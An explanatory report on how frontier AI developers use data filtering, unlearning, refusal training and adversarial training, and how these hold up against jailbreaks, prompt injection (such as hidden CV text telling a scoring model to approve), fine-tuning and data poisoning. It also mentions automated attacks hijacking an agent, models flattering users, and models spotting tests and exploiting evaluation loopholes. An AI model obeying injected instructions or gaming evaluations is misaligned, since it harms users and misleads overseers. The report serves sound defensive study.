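# Safety by design, safeguards and interpretability for frontier AI models: how they work and how they hold up under attack

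## What the methods protect against and how success is measured

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People use them to write software, analyse data and carry out tasks on a computer, and some of the same abilities would help a criminal write malware or a terrorist work with pathogens. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

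Developers try to make frontier AI models trustworthy in three ways: they design out hazards while building the model, add safeguards that block misuse and hostile instructions, and study what happens inside the model (interpretability). Which of these helps depends on where the harm comes from, and published success rates mean little unless the reader knows how testers measured them.

### How a language model works

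Most frontier models are language models at their core. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for each token that could come next, given the text so far. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

The computation passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many small processing units, called neurons, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. A large model has billions of weights. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. The weights are stored in a file that the developer keeps secret or publishes. They stay the same from one conversation to the next, while the activations are computed anew for each text. In a model that processes images, early layers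 might respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers might combine these into faces or objects. These features emerge in training and are not programmed by hand, so a developer cannot remove a dangerous fact by deleting a line from the file.

Training has two main stages. During pretraining, an algorithm runs the model on billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its prediction errors. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge, some of it hazardous if the data contained hazardous material. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and by using reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct. A model's tendency to refuse some requests comes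 largely from this stage. Many recent models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act.

People use AI models as part of larger systems. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Developers create an agent by connecting a model to tools such as a browser or a mailbox and letting it plan and act over many steps.

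### Four problems

The most familiar problem is a user who wants help with something harmful. The model refuses, and the user looks for a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets the model to do what its developer trained or configured it not to do. Jailbreaks have become harder to find, but users can still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. The developer usually runs the model on its own machines, so it can see the prompts and answers, block an exchange or close an account.

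In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a job candidate who adds hidden text to a CV, telling the recruiter's scoring model to approve the application. The model may comply. Older software has a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where the program expects data. Programmers can prevent this by making the database treat an input as data whatever it contains. A language model has no such boundary between instructions and data, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's hidden text all as tokens. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and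 that designers should focus on limiting the damage.

Training a model to refuse dangerous questions does little against prompt injection, because the injected instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as deleting a file or forwarding an email. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks, which defeat the developer's intent, from prompt injections, which defeat the user's.

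Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on private hardware and train it further, including on examples that undo its refusals. The developer cannot see this happening or recall the model after release. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists harmful fine-tuning as a separate attack from jailbreaking. Fine-tuning on harmful samples changes the model itself, whereas a jailbreak changes only the input.

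Finally, a model may misbehave with no attacker present. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, which can differ from what the developer intended. For instance, models trained on human approval tend to flatter users at the expense of the truth. Models also now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

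A safeguard can work well against one of these problems and fail against another. A filter on the developer's servers may stop many jailbreaks, but it does not protect against someone who runs the weights on their own hardware, and it will not flag harmless-looking text that a model produces to game a test.

### Safety by design and added protection

The idea of designing hazards out comes from chemical engineering. In 1974 a leak at a plant in Flixborough, England, caused one of the worst vapour cloud explosions up to that time. Plants of that type held large amounts of hot, flammable liquid under pressure, partly because each pass through the process converted little of the raw material and the rest had to be recycled. In 1977 Trevor Kletz, an engineer at the chemical company ICI, gave a lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". As Dennis Hendershot recounts in *Inherently Safer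 Design* (2012), Kletz proposed that engineers first ask whether a plant needs its hazardous materials at all, before turning to systems for controlling them. The same question applied to the plant at Bhopal, where the toxic substance that leaked in 1984 was an intermediate product that was convenient, but not essential, to store.

In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz uses fire as an example. A water spray is an active measure because someone or something has to turn it on, and the valves may not open. Insulation is passive. It doesn't have to be turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and fail to put it back. A non-flammable material is inherently safer than either because it removes the possibility of fire. Hendershot adds a procedural category for rules, training and emergency plans.

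Kletz called his suggestions "aims, not panaceas", and the limits he and Hendershot describe apply fairly well to AI. A process is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, and a change that reduces one hazard may increase another. Some hazards cannot be removed because the dangerous property is also the useful one, as with petrol, which has to burn. Much of the information in a model about biology or software flaws is likewise both useful and dangerous.

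*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the concept of inherently safe design to machine learning. It defines this as excluding a hazard instead of controlling it, for example by building an airship without hydrogen. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) adds that explaining a complex model after training does not make it inherently safe, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses to make decisions.

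Computing has a related principle, secure by design. Makers treat security as a requirement from the outset, assume that attacks will come, and give each component only the permissions it needs. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries endorsed the approach in CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023). According to CISA's *Secure Your Products*, the approach moves much of the burden of security from customers to makers, so that fewer customers suffer from a wrong setting or a late patch. The European standards body ETSI has now developed a standard for AI, EN 304 223. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents it as the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the AI life cycle. Secure by design is a looser notion than Kletz's because it also includes detection and response, which are active measures in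 his terms.

Safety standards rank measures in a fixed order, with inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) applies this order to AI. Design comes first because built-in properties are likely to last, whereas guards can fail or people can get round them, and users may not follow instructions. The main methods for frontier models fit into this order roughly as follows.

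| Method | Closest category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material out of training data | Inherent | The model lacks the knowledge, as far as the filter works |
| Restricting an agent's tools and permissions | Inherent, for the actions removed | A hijacked agent has no means to take those actions |
| Designs that aim to prove a system safe | Inherent in aim | A proof excludes a class of failures if its assumptions hold |
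| Training a model to refuse, or to ignore hostile instructions | Between inherent and added | The training changes the model itself, but the hazardous ability remains |
| Classifiers and probes | Added, active | They must detect an attack and trigger a response |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Added, active | Someone or something must act on the alarm |
| Interpretability tools | Inspection | They can reveal a fault, which other methods must then fix |

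Refusal training is the hardest method to classify. Developers do it while making the model, so it looks like design, but it works more like Kletz's insulation because it covers the hazard and someone with the weights can strip it off. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) likewise notes that a risk of jailbreaks remains after training on human preferences, and compares guardrails to the protective equipment in a nuclear plant. Data filtering fits the top row best, though the evidence so far supports it for complex scientific knowledge and not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

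Hendershot would not worry much about the borderline cases. Engineers can disagree over whether a reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction is inherently safer or merely passive, but the label makes no difference if the design is appropriate. For an AI model, asking what an attacker gains once a measure fails is more useful than settling the label. If an attacker gets past a classifier, the model behind it may still have the dangerous knowledge.

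### What attackers know and how testers imitate them

An attacker's chance of success can depend heavily on their access to the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one by someone with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and uses the same interface as ordinary users. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

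Nasr and colleagues further divide black-box access by whether the attacker sees the model's numerical scores for possible outputs or only the finished text. Scores can reveal when a failed attempt came close, which helps the attacker decide what to change next. White-box access, as the researchers define it, also lets the attacker read the activations and calculate how each change to the input would alter the output. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access.

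A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks, often ones that worked on earlier models. In an adaptive attack, the tester designs or tunes the attack against the particular safeguard. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but they are a poor guide to security. The safeguard's makers may have trained it on similar examples, and a real attacker who sees an old trick fail will try something else. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For the majority of the 12, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

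A safeguard's weakest point soon matters more than its typical strength, because attackers can discard whatever fails, keep what works and pass it on. This makes average performance a less suitable measure for safeguards than for most products, which rarely face deliberate searches for their weaknesses. Security researchers therefore assume an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing power. Nasr and colleagues would not consider a defence secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of chips could defeat it in 24 hours.

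Repetition alone changes the picture. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had 10 attempts. Suppose, for simplicity, that every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

and a value of 50% for ten attempts corresponds to a *p* of only about 6.7%. One hundred attempts at that rate would succeed 99.9% of the time. Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failures, which makes things worse for the defender, while some requests may resist every attempt, which makes things better. Still, 6.7%, 50% and 99.9% could all describe the same safeguard, and a rate without the number of tries is close to meaningless.

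Attack success rates are also easy to misread. The rate can be the share of attempts that work or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt works, and the second is usually higher. Results from different benchmarks are not comparable. The rate also depends on what counts as success. Automated graders make mistakes that an attack can exploit, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

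Tests of this kind cannot prove that a safeguard is secure, because a low attack success rate applies only to the attacks the testers tried. NIST points out that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the security proofs on which much of modern cryptography rests, and that developers adopt many safeguards because they appear to work in practice.

The strongest attacker is the right measure of a safeguard where one success could be catastrophic, or where one skilled person can publish a method that thousands then copy. It is less suitable where most abusers are unskilled and the harms are minor, because a reduction in volume may then be all that a developer needs. Nasr and colleagues themselves regard detectors as useful against opportunistic attacks.

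### False alarms and rare events

A safeguard that classifies inputs as harmful or harmless can make two kinds of error. It can let a harmful input through, which is a false negative, or flag a harmless one, which is a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Developers can change how suspicious an input must look before the safeguard flags it, which usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

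The trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms is harder when real attacks are rare. If a service handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest will flag 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
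| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |

The classifier raises about 5,095 flags, of which 95, or under 2%, are correct. The correct share is this low because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. Catching every harmful exchange would still leave the correct share just under 2%. Cutting the false positive rate by a factor of ten, to 0.005%, would raise it to about 16%.

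Whether 2% is acceptable depends on what the system does after a flag. If it withholds an answer, one harmless exchange in 2,000 goes unanswered, and a developer may accept that to stop 95 dangerous ones. If it closes the user's account, about 98 in 100 closures will be mistaken. If human reviewers check every flag, they will read more than 50 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

The five misses deserve as much scrutiny as the false alarms, because the 95% catch rate applies only to harmful exchanges like those in the test. An attacker who adapts will search for a kind of exchange that the classifier misses and can then use it repeatedly.

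## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A classifier that screens live exchanges has to catch each attack as it happens. Developers can also use classifiers for pretraining data filtering, which removes hazardous text before training so that the finished model lacks the knowledge an attacker wants. Of the methods for language models, this comes closest to Kletz's advice to do without the hazardous material. A jailbreak may still work on such a model, but the attacker gains little from it.

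Experiments on models well below frontier size support the method fairly well. It is weaker against a user who supplies the missing knowledge, and it can remove knowledge that doctors, biologists and security engineers need.

### How filtering works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most detailed public tests of filtering. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted models with little knowledge of biological weapons that were otherwise unaffected.

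The researchers first needed a measurable definition of the hazard, so they chose WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as virus genetics and bioterrorism. The questions are harmless but test knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge. A model's score is therefore only a proxy for its usefulness to a terrorist, which would also depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images and using tools.

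The next task was to find the relevant text in a training set of 550 billion tokens. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the hazardous topics, and a simple program searched the training data for them. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, could then read the rest and clear those that covered only harmless biology. This arrangement, called a cascade, saves computing power by using the classifier only on documents that the search flags. It used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training the model.

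The team built a strong and a weak version of the filter. The strong version dropped every document that the word search had caught, 8.42% of the pretraining documents, without using the classifier. The weak version did the same for most of the training but used the classifier in the final phase. In that phase, the team also replaced the removed documents with biology texts that the classifier had cleared, so that the model would still see a similar amount of science. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (learned numbers, mostly weights) from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data.

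A model can beat chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, where random guessing would score 25%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also used a second format, in which the model rates each answer separately without seeing the alternatives, and there the filtered models scored at about chance. The filtered models showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading and academic subjects outside biology.

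The filter achieved this by removing a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study's classifier can catch 98% of hazardous documents, but at that setting only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Developers can tolerate far more false alarms when filtering training data than in a live service, because losing a harmless web page from a huge collection does little harm. Missing a hazardous page may do more harm, since the model could learn from it.

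### Results from other models

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The models' score on hazardous questions fell by only 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the models' advantage over chance. Scores on ordinary subjects did not drop significantly. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

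Of the classifiers they compared on artificial test documents, a large model with written instructions performed best. But when they used it to recheck what a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly increased hazardous knowledge instead of reducing it, probably because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. A developer therefore has to judge a filter by the model it produces, which requires at least one training run.

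Two studies from 2026 examined how the effect changes with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because small models cannot show real dangerous abilities. They also removed individual tokens rather than whole documents. An article about farming may contain a single sentence on a pathogen, and a document filter must either discard the whole article or keep that sentence. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing power. Document filtering was much less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about one 30th of the computing power. For both methods, the effect grew with model size.

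Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though they trained each of the largest models only once. They suggest that a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which filtering does not prevent, while a larger model gains more from subject-specific facts, which filtering removes.

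Both studies used models smaller than the 6.9 billion parameters of *Deep Ignorance*, and evidence from larger models is thin. OpenAI said it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite a study that found filtering ineffective for that model. They suspect that implementation details matter a great deal, and developers rarely publish them. The word "filtering" can also refer to removing other kinds of content. The filtering described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, removed adult content and personal data, and the report leaves the detection of individual harms to future work.

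### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

Filtering has to happen before an expensive training run. Unlearning is cheaper because it starts with a finished model and tries to suppress what it has already learned. A widely used method, RMU, fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text produces activations close to a random pattern, while activations for other text stay roughly the same. Circuit breaking similarly pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original direction so that later layers cannot use them.

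A model that has unlearned something can answer questions about it as poorly as one that never learned it. O'Brien and colleagues found circuit breaking slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the model rated each answer separately. To distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge, researchers use relearning tests, in which they fine-tune the model and measure how much training it needs before the knowledge returns. Any model can learn a subject from enough text, so the result is only meaningful when compared with that of a model that never saw the material.

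In the most telling version, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions did not change. The articles could hardly have taught the circuit-broken models so much about biological threats, so the knowledge must already have been in their weights.

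Filtered models also take more hazardous text to relearn what was removed than models treated with RMU, but the size of the gap varies. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. After RMU, the model needed 13 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an untreated model, while filtered models needed 85 to 92 million. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, recovery after RMU took about two-thirds as much text as after document filtering, and one-thirteenth as much as after their most thorough token filtering. The RMU models had started out worse at predicting medical text than any of the filtered ones, so a poor score straight after treatment is a weak guide to how much text a model will need to recover.

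### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filtering depends on labels that are never complete. It also produces a single model with a fixed set of knowledge, so a developer that wants one version for virologists and another for the public has to train twice.

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses both problems. The developer trains on all the data but steers hazardous knowledge into a reserved part of the network. In Shilov and colleagues' version, text labelled hazardous changes only the reserved weights. The developer switches those weights off for some of the text labelled safe, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text without a clear label can change all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

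The main advantage of routing is that once the reserved weights have specialised in a subject, even unlabelled text on that subject tends to change those weights most. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. With ordinary filtering, a few overlooked Spanish stories taught the model a good deal of the language. With routing, the effect of overlooked stories grew more slowly. In the Wikipedia experiment, relearning biology after routing took 92 million tokens, as many as after the stricter of two filters. Routing needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

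Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every hazardous subject. They trained a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Anyone running the model can switch each module on or off, which gives 16 versions from one training run. When the training data was fully labelled, removing a module worked about as well as filtering that subject out of the data.

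With labels on only half of the data, GRAM did better than filtering, though the result was far from ignorance. The researchers measured what remained as a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training steps an ordinary model needs to predict the text equally well ÷ its total training steps

A ratio of 1 means no hazardous knowledge was removed. Filtering left a ratio of 0.85 and GRAM 0.60, so the GRAM model still predicted hazardous text as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training. The relearning tests were also mild, using only about half a million tokens. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

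### Open-weight models

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model permanently matters most for open-weight models, because users can disable most other safeguards after release. They can leave out any separate filter, and they can remove refusals by fine-tuning the model or by editing out the internal direction on which refusals largely depend. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

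Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and likely to encourage self-harm, it restored the earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss, whose larger version gets more than 3 million downloads a month. But openness also lets outsiders examine a model and improve its safety, and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) argues for it on those grounds.

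Tamper-resistant training tries to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. One approach, latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's activations to provoke harmful output and trains the model not to produce it. But most tamper-resistant safeguards fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, according to earlier studies reviewed by O'Brien and colleagues. One prominent method, TAR, also made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removing one laborious.

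By this standard, filtering is the best-supported method. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models still resisted substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. The team also tried training models on false information about the subject, but this did not help and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

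Training the model against the filtered subject can also strengthen filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed text to make one adjustment that worsened the model's predictions of medical text. At about 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as one trained with filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size.

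The absolute amounts are less impressive, as the following comparison shows.

| Study | Model and subject | Test of recovery | Filtering alone | Unlearning after training | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters, biology | Predicts biology text as well as an untreated model | 85–92 million tokens | 13 million | 92 million (gradient routing) |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion, medicine | Predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered model | 0.10 million | 0.15 million (on a filtered model) | 2.09 million (suppression during pretraining) |
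| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion, biological threats | Answers hazardous questions | Still resistant after about 300 million | Failed more than ten times sooner | No clear gain over filtering alone (false information added to training) |

Filtering alone held out for 0.1 million tokens in one experiment and for more than 300 million in another. Part of the difference is probably due to what each experiment measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and layout, which takes little text, whereas answering questions requires facts. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Shilov and colleagues also measured prediction and got 85 million. Such figures are useful for comparing methods within a study, but developers cannot use them to estimate how long a safeguard would last against a real attacker. Glarou and Jaggi's 2.09 million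 tokens, for example, equal only about 0.01% of the text they trained the model on.

Such an attack takes little computing power. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, and the team accepts that an attacker who can run 100 steps can run thousands more. The team expects good training data to be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. The need for such data would stop an amateur more reliably than a well-funded group with its own biologists.

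### Knowledge that the user or the model supplies

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the supplied text, so it complements filtering. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

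How much this matters is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right passage could read it without the model's help. That is convincing for a single abstract, but less so for an agent that searches on its own, picks out the relevant papers and combines them into a plan, which a novice would struggle to do. A developer that runs its own model can also use this weakness by giving a filtered model access to a restricted library only when it is working for vetted users.

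A capable model might also work out what the filter removed. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 language model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through them. They worry that the benefits of filtering could reverse once models are large enough to learn a subject from the few passages that slip through. Up to 5 billion parameters, filtering has instead become more effective as models grow, but nobody has published comparable results for frontier models. Casper and colleagues list the question as unsolved.

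Models trained on DNA and protein sequences give more reason for caution. Developers of such models, including the open-weight Evo 2, remove data on dangerous pathogens before training. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes tests in which researchers recovered harmful knowledge from such models anyway. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that a little fine-tuning was enough in some cases, and that useful signals were sometimes already present in the activations. One plausible reason is that dangerous organisms share much of their biology with harmless relatives that remain in the data. Text about weapons may overlap less with the rest of the training data, but the result shows that removing data does not always remove the knowledge.

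O'Brien and colleagues also suggest why filtering does little against tendencies such as toxic language or willingness to comply with harmful requests. They suspect that a model learns precise facts from a small set of documents, which a filter can remove, but can be rude without having learned anything specific. Some exposure to toxic text may even help a model recognise and avoid it.

### Knowledge that defenders need

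More thorough filtering also removes more useful knowledge from the model. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering out medical content slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology but had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects. Useful and dangerous knowledge overlap more in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw to fix it requires much the same skill as finding it to exploit it. Roland and colleagues accept that in such cases it may be impossible to separate the two cleanly by any method.

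When dangerous knowledge matters mainly to specialists, a developer could offer the public a filtered model and vetted users a complete one. The developer could make the complete model by adding the missing material back to the filtered one. Rathi and Radford find that this would be fairly efficient for a developer but still a considerable expense for an attacker. GRAM is designed to provide the same arrangement with a single model. Neither approach fully works for open-weight models, because anyone who receives the complete version can pass it on. With open weights, the developer has to decide once, for every future user, whether the knowledge does more good than harm.

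### Poisoned training data

The filters described so far screen for text that teaches dangerous knowledge. An attacker can also poison the training data by publishing text in the hope that a developer will collect it. This text might plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Because the text may teach nothing hazardous, a filter that screens for material about pathogens could let it through.

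Collecting more training data may do little to protect a model from poisoning. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as evidence that small absolute quantities of malicious text can be enough to influence a model, even as models and datasets grow. If poisoning instead required a fixed percentage of the data, a dataset ten times as large would need ten times as many poisoned documents. Size would then offer protection, because one attacker can write only a tiny share of the internet.

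This makes the few documents that a filter misses more important. An attacker can publish many variants of a malicious page, so enough may get through even a filter that catches 98% of them. Open-weight models give attackers further opportunities, because different people often modify them in several rounds before they reach a user. Casper and colleagues warn that any one of those people could insert a backdoor, and that it may be hard to find out afterwards who did it.

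## Training the model to refuse and to ignore hostile instructions

Filtering cannot remove knowledge that doctors, biologists and programmers need, so a generally useful model will contain some knowledge that could be used to do harm. Developers therefore train models to decline harmful requests and to disregard instructions that attackers hide in web pages or emails. This training changes the model's weights, so nothing extra has to run alongside the model. But it leaves the hazardous abilities in place, and its value depends on whether the learned behaviour survives attempts to undo it.

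OpenAI's tests show large gains in 2026 in resisting both jailbreaks and prompt injections. The gains have not continued with every release, and the simplest way to reverse a decline is to make the model refuse more requests, including some harmless ones.

### How developers train refusals

Preference training starts with a prompt and two answers that the model has written. A person marks the better one, which for a clearly harmful request would usually be a refusal. From many such choices, a second model, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r*. It does so by minimising

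−log σ(*r*(preferred answer) − *r*(rejected answer))

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The result is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write answers that score highly, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Without the penalty, the model would tend to find odd text that the reward model overrates. A simpler variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does without the reward model. It makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so, compared with the starting model.

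The trained model tends to refuse requests that resemble the ones raters wanted it to refuse. Nobody has written down the rule it follows, and a request in unusual wording may not resemble the examples closely enough for the model to refuse it.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, trains a model using a written list of principles. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. A model then picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and these choices replace human judgments about harm in preference training. The reward still comes from a learned score, but anyone can read the principles behind it, and the developer can change one without hiring raters to relabel the data.

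A model trained on such judgments may not learn the principles behind them. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI described in 2024, the model learns the safety policy and how to apply it. The developer gives a reasoning model a prompt with the relevant part of the policy, lets it reason about the case, and keeps the examples that a judge model rates highly. The developer then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers, so that the model has to recall the policy from its weights. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the judge rewards answers that comply with the policy. OpenAI hid the reasoning from the judge at this stage to avoid teaching the model to write reasoning that merely looks good.

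Researchers disagree about how much reasoning strengthens refusals. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reasoning helps models follow policies and resist attempts to get round them. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, cite studies in which reasoning models recognised that a request was harmful and then gradually reinterpreted it as harmless. Other attacks they cite manipulate the reasoning, so a longer chain of thought gives an attacker more to manipulate as well as giving the model more chances to notice a problem.

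Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, assesses the safety of the model's answer rather than of the user's request. Someone who asks which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed may be a worried parent or may want to hurt a flatmate. A model that can only comply or refuse will serve one of them badly. A partial answer could list the products to keep apart and explain what to do after exposure, but leave out anything that would help to produce more gas. In training, an answer that breaks the safety policy receives a penalty that grows with the seriousness of the breach. Safe answers earn reward for being helpful, which can include explaining a refusal and suggesting an alternative, so a flat refusal earns little when a useful safe answer exists.

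OpenAI measures the result as the share of cases in which neither the model's answer nor its actions break the policy. In some of its test conversations about self-harm and violence, no single message reveals the user's intent, so the model has to infer it from the whole exchange. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better on these tests than its predecessors.

### Adversarial training

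The methods above teach the model which answers its developer wants. To make the behaviour hold under pressure, developers also train on attacks. Adversarial training, which researchers first developed for image classifiers, treats the problem as a contest:

min over θ of E[ max over *x′* in *A*(*x*) of *L*(θ, *x′*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is a request, *y* is the answer the developer wants, and *A*(*x*) is the set of versions of the request that an attacker may use, such as every rewording up to a certain length. The loss *L* is high when a model with weights θ answers badly. The attacker picks the version *x′* with the highest loss, and the developer picks the weights that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged (E) over the training requests.

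Training only on known jailbreaks saves effort but can leave the model vulnerable to other attacks. The highest loss on a list of attacks can never exceed the highest loss over the whole of *A*(*x*), so training can bring the first close to zero while the second hardly changes. The worst attack also changes along with the weights. For instance, once a model has learned to refuse harmful requests presented as fiction, a different disguise will work better, and a list drawn up before training may not include it. A search inside the training loop looks for attacks that work against the current model.

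The search is never complete, and it is harder for text than for images. With an image, an attacker can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the loss. Text consists of separate tokens that can't be changed slightly, and the number of possible rewordings is enormous. A low loss may just mean that the search was poor. *A*(*x*) is also hard to define for language, because it would have to cover every way of persuading a model.

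OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to search for attacks by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a group of defender models in settings where an injection might appear, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. GPT-Red earned reward for causing a valid failure, while the defenders had to resist the attack and complete the original task, so they could not earn it by doing nothing. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. The training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs.

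The finished attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human testers. It also took over an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

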